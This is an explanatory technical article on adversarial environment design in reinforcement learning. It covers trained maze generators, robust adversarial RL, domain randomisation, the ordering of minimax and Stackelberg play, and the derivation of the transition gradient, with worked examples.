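# Reinforcement learning against a trained adversarial environment

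## What does it mean to train an environment against an agent?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot. Usually a programmer builds the environment beforehand and doesn't change it while the agent learns. In a smaller line of research, researchers train the environment too. A second learner controls part of it and gets more reward when the agent does badly. Researchers have used this method to design difficult game levels and to train robot controllers that keep working when weight or friction changes.

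### One maze, two learners

*Learning to Design Games* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) uses a maze on a square grid. The agent starts in the north-west corner and has to reach the south-east corner in as few steps as possible, while a second learner places walls to make the walk as long as possible. The agent needs eight steps on an empty five-by-five grid, but sixteen if the walls leave only a corridor that snakes back and forth across the grid.

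The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process, written $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, here the cells of the grid, and $A$ is the set of actions, here a step north, south, east or west. The transition function $P(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking that action in that state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

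A policy $\pi_\phi(a|s)$ gives the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The subscript $\phi$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, typically the weights of a neural network. The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards over an episode,

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} R_t .$$

If every step in the maze costs one point and there is no discounting, the return is minus the number of steps: −8 on the empty grid and −16 in the corridor. The value function $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards under a given policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$. Many training methods rest on the policy gradient, which is the direction of change in $\phi$ that raises the expected return fastest:

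$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a|s)\; Q(s,a)\big].$$

The agent plays some episodes, and the update then makes the actions that led to high returns more likely and the others less likely.

All of this leaves $P$ fixed. But the walls of the maze are part of $P$, since a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Zhang and colleagues gave the transition function adjustable parameters $\theta$ and wrote it $P_\theta$. In the plain version of their maze, $\theta$ records which cells contain a wall. In a second version, with soft walls, each cell has a probability of blocking an agent that tries to enter it. These probabilities add up to 1 over the grid, and none may exceed 0.5. The most damaging choice is to put 0.5 on each of the two cells next to the start (or next to the end). Every route passes through one of them, so the agent needs two attempts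 on average to make that step.

Some papers call the agent the "protagonist" or "student". The environment adversary is the learner that sets $\theta$ to the agent's disadvantage, and some papers call it the "teacher". A level is one environment with every parameter in $\theta$ filled in. A generator is a policy or model that produces levels and learns from the results.

### The game between them

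The maze is a zero-sum game, because the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's reward. If one side's strategy is fixed, the other side faces an ordinary optimisation problem, and the solution is its best response. For a fixed layout, the agent's best response is the shortest path.

The adversary's best response depends on how the agent moves through a maze, so no single layout is hardest for every agent. Zhang and colleagues trained a maze generator against four different agents. Against one that always finds the shortest path, the generator settled on long narrow corridors without forks. Against a depth-first searcher, which follows each branch to its end before backing out, it produced wide enclosed areas with a single entrance, where the searcher had to visit every cell twice. Against an agent that keeps a wall on its right-hand side, it produced highly symmetric mazes with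 zigzag walls. Against a small neural network that had limited training and made some of its moves at random, it produced mazes full of forks.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither side gains by changing alone. A game of this kind has at least one equilibrium when it has finitely many states and actions. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) includes this standard result in its preliminaries. The equilibrium may require a player to act at random. In rock, paper, scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who knows it, so the safe policy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability.

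Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, showed how much the training opponent matters, using a toy version of soccer with two players on a four-by-five grid. One policy learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates $Q(s,a)$, against an opponent who moved at random, and it won 99.4 per cent of its games against that opponent. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it, which amounts to computing an approximate best response. The frozen policy won no games. Q-learning looks for deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. A second policy, trained by a method that plans for the worst opponent move, won 37.5 per cent of its games against its own challenger. In theory it should have broken even, and Littman concluded that its training had not yet converged.

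An agent trained in a fixed environment is much like the policy trained only against random opponents. It can look excellent in the conditions it was trained in and fail completely in conditions chosen to exploit its habits.

### Randomising instead

Domain randomisation is a simpler remedy that needs no opponent. It draws the environment parameters at random during training, so that the learner trains on many variations and cannot rely on any one of them. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested the hypothesis that with enough variation in the simulator, the real world would appear to the model as another variation. They trained an object detector, rather than an agent that acts, on crude simulated images with random textures, lights, camera positions and clutter. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on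 average.

Others applied the same method to physics. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, describes policies that trained with random mass, friction, damping and delay and then pushed objects on real hardware. It also covers OpenAI's robot hand, which manipulated a physical Rubik's Cube. OpenAI widened the random ranges as the policy improved, so the training environment already depended partly on the agent. By 2026 researchers had applied the idea to language models that use software tools. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) uses noisy text, temporary interface errors and irrelevant tools in place of the sensor noise and unusual friction used in robotics.

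*GzDRL* (2026) trained a simulated quadrotor to balance an inverted pendulum, once with fixed physical parameters and once with mass, inertia and motor response redrawn every ten episodes from within ten per cent of their normal values. The policy from randomised training scored slightly lower during training (398 against 428), but averaged a higher reward on 1,000 test episodes with random parameters (643 against 440, with standard deviations of 232 and 176). Advocates of the method hope for this pattern of a small loss in training and a larger gain under variation, but this is only one task and the scores varied widely.

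Domain randomisation differs from adversarial training in that it samples environments without regard to the agent. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a uniform distribution over the environment parameters, whatever the agent's current policy. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) describes it as a limiting case in which the teacher's reward is the same for every level, so the teacher samples levels at random.

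That indifference is a problem when the important levels are rare. If each cell of a grid independently holds a wall with probability one quarter, a given row of ten cells is all wall in about one in a million layouts. In *PAIRED*, Jaques and Dennis (2021) show an agent that trained on random obstacles and then never found the goal in a simple floor plan of four rooms, because it had spent too little time near long walls to learn to walk around them. The floor plan could have come up in training, but it was very unlikely to.

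An adversary deliberately searches for cases where the agent does badly. He and Xu describe adversarial training as domain randomisation that optimises the lower tail of the agent's results instead of their average. They think this caution is worthwhile when the conditions of use are unknown and failure would be serious, but that it needlessly reduces performance otherwise. Whether to use an adversary therefore depends on how serious failure would be and how rare the bad cases are.

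### What the adversary controls, and what it is for

Dennis and colleagues use a notation that covers most versions of the problem. The transition function takes the environment parameters $\theta$ as an extra input, so the next state depends on the current state, the agent's action and $\theta$, which may change between time steps. For example, $\theta$ could describe a maze layout that stays fixed for the whole episode, or a gust of wind that changes at every step.

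The adversary may therefore set transition probabilities directly, as in the soft-walled maze, choose the positions of obstacles, or apply forces. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) chose forces, partly because they can stand in for errors in the simulator. Every simulator has errors, and nobody can list them all, but many have the same effect as an extra push. High friction, for instance, acts like a force at the point of contact against the direction of motion. An agent trained to withstand well-aimed pushes may then also withstand errors that nobody thought to model. Pinto and colleagues add that a simulated adversary can have "super-powers" that the agent lacks, such as the ability to suddenly change an object's mass. The benchmark suite *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) also includes disturbances to the agent's observations, rewards and actions,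 in a random version and a harder adversarial one.

Someone might train an environment against an agent for two different reasons, and the first is to get the environment itself. Zhang and colleagues had game design in mind, and mention shop layouts and traffic signals as further uses. Their maze succeeds if it is hard for the agent, or eventually the human player, that it targets. The agent doesn't have to learn anything from the maze, and the right-hand walker in their experiment couldn't, because it follows a fixed rule.

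Pinto et al. and Dennis et al. use the adversary only to improve the agent, and discard it after training. They succeed if the agent performs well in conditions the adversary never produced, which is called zero-shot transfer when the agent gets no further training in those conditions. Showing that an adversary finds an agent's weaknesses is therefore not enough to show that the agent overcomes them.

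### Where the idea came from

Control engineers treated disturbance as an opponent long before anyone trained neural networks this way. Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, trace the idea to the 1960s, when engineers who wanted one controller for a whole family of systems saw that game theory could help. The theory of continuous-time games was then too undeveloped to supply general methods. Those came with H-infinity control, which George Zames, J. William Helton and others introduced in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Engineers use it to design a controller that keeps errors small under the worst disturbance of a given size. The chapter belongs to *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems* (1995), which develops the theory as a zero-sum game in which the controller minimises a cost and the disturbance maximises it.

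Reinforcement learning borrowed the idea of treating model errors as disturbances. Morimoto and Doya explain it in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2000 conference paper that became a journal article in 2005. When a model is wrong, the real system drifts away from the predicted state, and one can treat the drift as a disturbance that an unknown process feeds into a correct model. Such disturbances are often strongly correlated, so the usual assumption of independent random noise may not hold. But if the controller keeps the amplification from disturbance to error within a bound $\kappa$, the small gain theorem guarantees stability for every stable modelling error whose own amplification is below $1/\kappa$, whatever its form.

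Morimoto and Doya turned this into a learning method with an actor that controls the system and a "disturber" that learns the worst disturbance. The disturber pays a penalty that grows with the square of the force it applies, and if the penalty is too small, the problem has no solution. They tested the method on swinging a simulated pendulum upright. With a weight of 1 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.01, both their controller and a standard one learned the task, and the standard one needed fewer swings. With 3 kilograms and a coefficient of 0.3, only their controller succeeded.

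Littman's 1994 paper brought Markov games from game theory to reinforcement learning. These are decision processes in which a second player, with its own set of actions, tries to minimise the first player's reward. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman later noted that mathematicians had studied the same model as stochastic games since 1953, four years before Markov decision processes appeared. An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case in which the second player has only one action in every state.

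Two 2017 papers applied these ideas to deep neural networks. In March, Pinto and colleagues published a method in which the adversary pushes a simulated robot at every time step, which they presented as an extension of Morimoto and Doya's work. In July, Zhang and colleagues published their work on the maze, where the environment learns by its own policy gradient.

Training an environment against an agent resembles training a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates samples, usually images, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Both are minimax games. But Zhang and colleagues point out that an environment generator has no real samples to imitate. It learns how good a maze is only after an agent has trained and walked in it, which is slow. Small continuous adjustments are also often impossible, because a wall is either there or not. Without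 real examples, only the objective and any limits the designer imposes push the generator towards levels a person would consider sensible. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had to prevent their generator from placing walls that sealed the agent off from the exit.

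## What do the two sides optimise, and does it matter who moves first?

A game designer who wants a hard level and a robotics engineer who wants a robust controller are solving different optimisation problems.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the designer's problem in a general form. Let $H$ be the agent's trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states, actions and rewards. The designer chooses any function $O(H)$ that scores trajectories, and looks for

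$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[O(H) \,\big|\, P_\theta,\, \pi_{\phi^*(\theta)}\big], \qquad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\max_\phi\, \mathbb{E}\big[G \,\big|\, P_\theta,\, \pi_\phi\big].$$

The agent always maximises its own return $G$, and the designer scores the behaviour of an agent that has already adapted to $\theta$. $O$ could be highest for a maze of middling difficulty, or for a shop layout in which customers stay a long time. The adversarial case is the choice $O(H) = -G$. With $J(\phi,\theta)$ for the agent's expected return, the designer's problem becomes

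$$\min_\theta \max_\phi J(\phi,\theta).$$

The solution is the environment in which a fully adapted agent does worst. In the five-by-five maze it is the snaking corridor.

The robotics engineer has the same quantity to work with but needs the two operations in the other order:

$$\max_\phi \min_\theta J(\phi,\theta).$$

Here the solution is a single policy, the one with the best worst case. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem and states its underlying assumption that the adversary has access to the agent's policy when it picks the environment. In both formulas the inner side moves second and can adapt to the outer side's choice.

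### A game with two routes

Suppose an agent must choose the left or right route, and the environment blocks one of them. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its route is open and 0 otherwise.

In the designer's order, the environment places the block first. The agent then learns to take the open route and earns 1. In the robust learner's order, the agent commits to a route first, the environment blocks it, and the agent earns 0.

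Now let both sides randomise. The agent goes left with probability $p$ and the environment blocks the left route with probability $q$, so

$$J(p,q) = p(1-q) + (1-p)q.$$

Suppose the environment is given $p$ but not the direction the agent will turn. Blocking left leaves the agent with $1-p$ on average, and blocking right leaves it with $p$. The environment picks whichever is smaller, so the agent's best choice is $p = 1/2$, which secures 1/2. Suppose instead that the agent is given $q$. It can earn the larger of $q$ and $1-q$, which the environment minimises by choosing $q = 1/2$. The value is 1/2 in both cases, so the order no longer matters.

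Whether the order matters depends on what each side knows when it chooses. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020), an agent plays against "nature". The maximum and minimum can be swapped without changing the value if nature sees only the probabilities of the agent's actions, but nature has a second-mover advantage if it sees the action itself. Information can also help the agent. If the agent can see the block before it chooses, the policy "take the open route" earns 1 against every environment, so the value is 1 in both orders.

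Memory can partly make up for not seeing the environment's choice. Wang and colleagues analyse a repeated version in which the open route gives a reward of 1, the blocked route gives −1, and the agent returns to the fork after every trip. The environment must choose one route to block and keep it blocked. An agent without memory can guarantee an expected return of only 0, for example by tossing a coin at every visit. An agent with memory can toss a coin once, then keep its route if it was open and switch if it wasn't. Its expected return is $\gamma^3/(1-\gamma^2)$ whichever route is blocked, or about 3.8 when $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that knew the blocked route from the start would get about 4.7, so the agent that moves first loses only the expected reward from the first trip. If the environment could choose the blocked route at random on each visit, the agent would have nothing to learn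 and the value would fall back to 0. Walls and friction coefficients often stay fixed for a whole episode, so a policy with memory can work out which environment it is in.

### When the order makes no difference

In a zero-sum game, moving first never helps. Take any policy $\phi'$ and any environment $\theta'$. Then

$$\min_\theta J(\phi',\theta) \;\le\; J(\phi',\theta') \;\le\; \max_\phi J(\phi,\theta').$$

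The left side does not depend on $\theta'$ and the right side does not depend on $\phi'$. The inequality therefore still holds when $\phi'$ maximises the left side and $\theta'$ minimises the right side:

$$\max_\phi \min_\theta J(\phi,\theta) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_\phi J(\phi,\theta).$$

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two values are equal in any finite zero-sum game where both sides may randomise. The expected payoff in such a game is $\mu^\top A \nu$, where $A$ is the table of payoffs and $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the two sides' probabilities. This payoff is linear in each side's probabilities, so a half-and-half mixture of two strategies earns the average of what they earn separately. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023) lists later extensions. The best known, from the 1950s, replaces linearity with the weaker condition that,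 roughly, the payoff has a single hill for the maximising side and a single valley for the minimising side.

Markov games are harder, because an early move changes which states come later. The return is then no longer linear in each side's policy, as Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, point out. Lloyd Shapley nonetheless proved in 1953 that the order doesn't matter in discounted zero-sum Markov games. The idea is to treat each state as a small matrix game. If the agent plays $a$ and the adversary plays $b$ in state $s$, the entry in the table is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

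$$Q^*(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big], \qquad V^*(s) = \max_\mu \min_\nu\, \mu^\top Q^*(s)\, \nu .$$

The order of the maximum and minimum doesn't change the game's value under the standard conditions, which are finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and freedom for both sides to randomise in every state. Von Neumann's theorem allows the two to be swapped in each state, and discounting ensures that the equations for the state values have exactly one solution. Pinto and colleagues rely on results of this kind when they treat the minimax solution and the Nash equilibrium of their game as equivalent.

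*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) compares two adversaries that interfere with a robot's actions. The first replaces the agent's action $a$ with its own action $b$ with probability $\alpha$. The second blends the two, so that the robot executes $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$. Against the first adversary, some deterministic policy is optimal and it doesn't matter who moves first. The two actions never combine, so the agent's best action in a state doesn't depend on what the adversary would do there.

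Against the blending adversary, Tessler and colleagues proved that the best deterministic policy can have a strictly lower worst-case reward than a randomised one. For example, let both actions lie between −1 and 1, let $\alpha = 1/2$, and let the reward be the distance of the executed action from zero. If the agent always plays a fixed action $a$, the adversary plays $b = -a$ and the reward is zero. If the agent instead picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, its average reward is 1/2 for every $b$.

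### Why neural networks lose the guarantee

In deep reinforcement learning, $\phi$ and often $\theta$ are network weights rather than probabilities. Averaging the weights of a network that always goes left and one that always goes right doesn't necessarily produce a network that goes each way half the time. A network can still output random actions, but the return is no longer a simple function of the weights. It can have many local optima for both sides, which makes the problem nonconvex-nonconcave, and the minimax theorem doesn't apply.

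*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives a small example in which the order of moves matters. One player chooses $x$ to minimise $\sin(x+y)$, and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. Whoever moves second can set the sum to any value, so the result is 1 if the maximiser moves second and −1 if the minimiser does. No pair of choices is stable, because at least one player could always do better by changing its number. If each side drew whole networks at random from a distribution, the minimax theorem would hold under mild conditions and the order would not matter, but ordinary training produces one network per side.

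According to *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025), the earlier guarantees of Dennis and colleagues assumed a payoff table in which the agent chooses from a finite set of deterministic policies, but their method trains a neural network that randomises its actions against a neural generator. The guarantees also hold only at a Nash equilibrium, and nothing ensures that training reaches one.

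The order of moves doesn't always affect the value. Zeng and colleagues proved that both orders give the same value for a class of very wide networks when the adversary can change only the rewards, within a convex set. They showed that any two policies are joined by a continuous path along which the return never drops below the lower of the two policies' returns, and that the same path works for every reward function. The proof also uses the fact that the return is linear in the rewards. The return isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so the theorem doesn't cover an adversary that moves walls or changes friction.

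Without the theorem, one has to choose an order and look for its solution. When the payoff is continuous and both sides choose from closed, bounded sets, a solution exists for either order, but finding it is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known for all cases. Jin and colleagues therefore defined a local version, the local minimax point. In the designer's order, it is a pair $(\theta^*,\phi^*)$ such that, for every small enough $\delta$ and all $\theta$ and $\phi$ within $\delta$ of the pair,

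$$J(\phi,\theta^*) \;\le\; J(\phi^*,\theta^*) \;\le\; \max_{\|\phi'-\phi^*\|\le h(\delta)} J(\phi',\theta).$$

The left inequality means the agent has no better policy nearby. The right one means a small change to the environment cannot lower the return once the agent has adjusted slightly in response. The agent's allowed adjustment $h(\delta)$ must shrink to zero along with $\delta$, but it may be larger than $\delta$.

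Another of their examples shows how a local minimax point differs from a Nash equilibrium. The payoff is $-x^2 + 5xy - y^2$, which $x$ minimises and $y$ maximises, and both start at 0. If $y$ stays at 0, the minimiser gains by moving in either direction, because $-x^2$ falls. So $(0,0)$ is not a Nash equilibrium. But if the maximiser can respond, its best reply is $y = 5x/2$, and the payoff becomes $5.25x^2$, which rises as $x$ moves away from 0. So $(0,0)$ is a local minimax point. At such a point, a small change to the environment can make the task harder for a fixed agent, but not for one that adapts.

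Jin and colleagues show that some games have no local minimax points, and that the global solution can be a point where the gradient isn't zero, so a method that searches for flat points would miss it. In $0.2xy - \cos y$, for instance, the minimiser's best choice is $x = 0$, because the payoff's two peaks, at $y = \pi$ and $y = -\pi$, are then equally high. At either peak, the payoff still slopes in the $x$ direction.

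### What each kind of solution guarantees

A saddle point is a pair $(\phi^*,\theta^*)$ with

$$J(\phi,\theta^*) \;\le\; J(\phi^*,\theta^*) \;\le\; J(\phi^*,\theta) \quad \text{for all } \phi \text{ and } \theta.$$

A saddle point $(\phi^*,\theta^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. It solves both problems at once, since no environment can push its agent's return below $J(\phi^*,\theta^*)$ and no agent can exceed that return in its environment. A designer and an engineer could run the same training, with one using the resulting agent and the other using the environment.

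In a Stackelberg solution, the leader commits first and the follower gives its best response. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* that this describes robust control better than a simultaneous game, because engineers fix a policy before testing it in uncertain conditions. The agent is then the leader, whereas in the designer's problem the environment leads.

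Only the leader's strategy comes with a worst-case guarantee. In the two-route game, an agent that leads with $p = 1/2$ secures 1/2. The environment then does equally well with any block, so "always block left" is a valid best response. These two strategies form a Stackelberg solution but not a saddle point, because the agent could earn 1 by switching to the right route. If the environment leads and always blocks left, the agent's best response is to go right every time, but this policy earns nothing if the environment blocks right instead. An engineer who wants a robust controller should therefore make the agent the leader.

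In training, the leader is the side that learns more slowly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a Stackelberg game as two nested loops. The inner loop trains the follower until it converges, and the outer loop then changes the leader a little. Updating both sides at the same rate corresponds to a simultaneous game, which can have a different solution. Garrido-Merchán also writes that the leader's advantage does not matter in zero-sum games, but this is true only where the minimax theorem holds. It may not hold when the two sides are optimising network weights, so their relative learning speed can change which problem they solve.

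A leader has to allow for the follower's reaction. If the environment leads, the slope of its objective is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}.$$

The second term measures how the agent's re-adaptation changes the return. It is zero when the agent is at a smooth optimum, because $\partial J/\partial\phi = 0$ there. This justifies how Zhang and colleagues train the agent until it is close to optimal, then hold it fixed while they update the environment. The term can matter when the two objectives aren't exact opposites, as in Huang and colleagues' version, where the adversary is also rewarded for keeping the task solvable.

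The ability to commit can itself also benefit the leader in such games. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, the leader's first action always gives it one point more than its second. In simultaneous play, the leader therefore uses the first action, the follower responds, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to a fifty-fifty mixture, the follower is indifferent between its own actions, and the leader gets 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. This works only if the follower can observe the commitment.

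Monette and colleagues aim for a weaker solution, a first-order Nash equilibrium, which a gradient method can provably reach under suitable conditions. At such a point, neither side can expect to gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by following its own gradient. For an agent with unrestricted weights and an environment restricted to a set $\Theta$, the conditions are

$$\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi^*,\theta^*)\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \max_{\theta\in\Theta,\ \|\theta-\theta^*\|\le 1} \big\langle -\nabla_\theta J(\phi^*,\theta^*),\ \theta-\theta^* \big\rangle \le \varepsilon .$$

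These conditions involve only slopes at one point, so they can hold where the agent does very badly. Suppose the agent in the two-route game sets $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ with a single weight $w$, and both $p$ and $q$ equal 0.999. The agent almost always walks into the block and earns about 0.002. Its gradient with respect to $w$ is $p(1-p)(1-2q)$, or about −0.001, because $p$ barely changes with $w$ when $p$ is close to 1. The environment can gain at most 0.001 by raising $q$ to 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this counts as a first-order equilibrium, although the agent could earn 0.999 by going right.

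## How is the environment's own policy updated?

Training requires the gradient of the return with respect to the environment parameters, $\nabla_\theta J$, whichever solution the designer wants. The agent's gradient comes from the policy gradient formula, a standard tool since the 1990s. Zhang and colleagues derived the environment's gradient from the same formula by swapping the roles of agent and environment.

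### The environment as a decision-maker

At each time step the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the transition function draws the next state $s'$ with probability $P_\theta(s'|s,a)$. The transition function thus has the form of a policy that takes the pair $(s,a)$ as input and randomly chooses $s'$ as output. The agent then picks its next action $a'$ with probability $\pi_\phi(a'|s')$, and the pair $(s',a')$ becomes the next input. Zhang and colleagues call this description the dual Markov decision process.

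| | Agent's process | Dual process |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s$ | the pair $(s,a)$ |
| Action | $a$ | the next state $s'$ |
| Policy | $\pi_\phi(a\mid s)$ | $P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$ |
| Dynamics | $P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$ | from $(s,a)$ and $s'$ to $(s',a')$ with probability $\pi_\phi(a'\mid s')$ |
| Reward | $R(s,a)$ | $R(s,a)$ |

For example, suppose the agent is in the north-west corner of the soft-walled maze and tries to step east. The state of the dual process is then "north-west corner, east", and the environment's action is either to admit the agent to the next cell or to leave it in the corner. The agent's policy then supplies the next direction. The episode ends when the environment's action is a terminal state, such as the exit.

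Three theorems connect the two processes. The first matches every trajectory in one process with exactly one trajectory in the other, and the two have the same probability. Zhang and colleagues left out the proofs for lack of space, but writing out the probability of a trajectory shows why this holds:

$$p(s_1)\;\pi_\phi(a_1|s_1)\;P_\theta(s_2|s_1,a_1)\;\pi_\phi(a_2|s_2)\;P_\theta(s_3|s_2,a_2)\cdots$$

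In the agent's process, the $\pi_\phi$ factors are decisions and the $P_\theta$ factors are dynamics. The dual process swaps these roles but leaves the product unchanged, so matching trajectories have the same probability. By the second theorem, they also have the same return, because the rewards and the discount factor are the same in both processes. The third theorem follows from the other two and states that the expected returns are equal. Choosing $\theta$ to minimise the agent's return is therefore the same problem as finding a policy with the lowest return in the dual process, and any policy gradient method can be applied to it.

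### The transition gradient

In the dual process, the policy gradient theorem gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(s'|s,a)\; Q^E\big((s,a),s'\big)\big],$$

where $Q^E((s,a),s')$ is the return that follows if the environment answers the pair $(s,a)$ with $s'$. That return consists of the reward for the present step and the discounted value of the state where the agent lands:

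$$Q^E\big((s,a),s'\big) = R(s,a) + \gamma V(s').$$

The immediate reward contributes nothing to the gradient. By the time the environment chooses $s'$, the agent has already earned $R(s,a)$, and it gets the same amount whatever $s'$ turns out to be. Since $P\,\nabla\log P = \nabla P$ and the probabilities always add up to 1,

$$\sum_{s'} P_\theta(s'|s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(s'|s,a)\,R(s,a) = R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{s'} P_\theta(s'|s,a) = 0 .$$

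A term that doesn't depend on the choice, and so averages to zero in this way, is known as a baseline. What remains is $\gamma V(s')$. Zhang and colleagues write the result without the $\gamma$ and call it the transition gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(s'|s,a)\; V(s')\big].$$

The paper describes $Q^E$ and $V$ as equal, but by its definitions they differ by the immediate reward and the discount factor. The error is harmless because the reward term averages to zero in the update and the constant factor $\gamma$ only scales the step. The expectation also weights each transition at time $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$. Dropping these weights gives later transitions more influence, which can change the direction of the update.

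The reward drops out only if it doesn't depend on where the agent lands. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treat the more general case, which includes games that pay the agent for arriving at a goal. In terms of rewards, their formula for the effect of a single transition probability is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P(s'|s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\; \pi(a|s)\; \big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

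where $d(s)$ is the discounted share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$. The environment thus has the most influence where the agent often goes. If the agent never enters some corner of a maze, $d(s)$ is zero there, and the gradient carries no information about what a wall in that corner would do.

The same gradient follows from linear algebra. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) treats $\theta$ as the adversary's policy in a zero-sum game and writes the values of all states as $V = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi$. Here $P_\pi$ is the table of state-to-state probabilities under the agent's policy and $r_\pi$ lists the expected immediate rewards. If the rewards don't depend on $\theta$, differentiating gives

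$$\nabla_\theta V = \gamma\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\,(\nabla_\theta P_\pi)\,V .$$

The inverse matrix gives the discounted visit counts, the middle factor is the shift in transition probabilities, and $V$ is the value of the states that gain or lose probability. The expression includes the factor $\gamma$ and no longer contains the immediate reward.

### One update by hand

Take an environment with a single uncertain transition. The next state has value 1 with probability $p$ and value 0 otherwise, and one parameter sets the probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$, $p$ is 0.5. The derivative of $\log p$ is $1-p$ and the derivative of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p$, so with $\gamma = 1$ the transition gradient is

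$$p\,(1-p)\cdot 1 + (1-p)(-p)\cdot 0 = p(1-p) = 0.25 .$$

The environment is trained to minimize the return, so it updates $\theta$ by gradient descent. A step of size 1 takes $\theta$ from 0 to −0.25 and lowers $p$ to about 0.44. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the gradient would be 0.225 and $p$ would still fall to about 0.44.

In practice the environment has to estimate the average from sampled transitions. Here half of the samples give an estimate of 0.5 and the other half give 0. If we add an immediate reward of 10 and leave it in the formula, the two estimates become 5.5 and −5. Their average is still 0.25, but the environment would need far more samples to estimate it accurately. Subtracting the expected value of 0.5 from the original values instead makes every sample exactly 0.25, because the good transition gives $0.5\times 0.5$ and the bad one gives $(-0.5)\times(-0.5)$.

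Further steps would push $p$ towards 0, and nothing in the gradient stops it. The designer therefore has to restrict the environment to a permitted set, and each update has to stay inside it. Wang, Xu and colleagues do this with a method they call transition mirror ascent, which moves along the gradient but charges a penalty for distance from the previous probabilities. If the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, and any probabilities are allowed, the update has a simple form:

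$$P_{\text{new}}(s'|s,a) \;\propto\; P_{\text{old}}(s'|s,a)\; e^{-\beta\,[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')]} .$$

With $\beta = 1$, one step in the example lowers $p$ from 0.5 to 0.27. As $\beta$ grows, the update moves directly to the worst permitted next state. Wang, Xu and colleagues show that the update then matches a step of dynamic programming, the older approach to robust decision problems that repeatedly recomputes each state's worst-case value from the values of its successors.

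Using a separate parameter for every combination of $s$, $a$ and $s'$ is practical only for small problems. One alternative for larger problems starts from transition probabilities estimated from data and reweights them by an exponential factor that depends on features of the states and actions, so it needs only a few parameters. Another, for continuous states, uses a weighted mixture of normal distributions with adjustable means. In both, a limit on how far the parameters may move from the user's estimate keeps the adversary plausible.

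### Holding the agent fixed

The transition gradient holds the agent's policy fixed during the update, as part of the dynamics. But the designer cares about $h(\theta) = \max_\phi J(\phi,\theta)$, the return after the agent has adapted, and the agent will adapt again as soon as the environment changes. This re-adaptation doesn't affect the gradient of $h$ when the agent is at a smooth optimum, but the best response can also jump from one policy to another.

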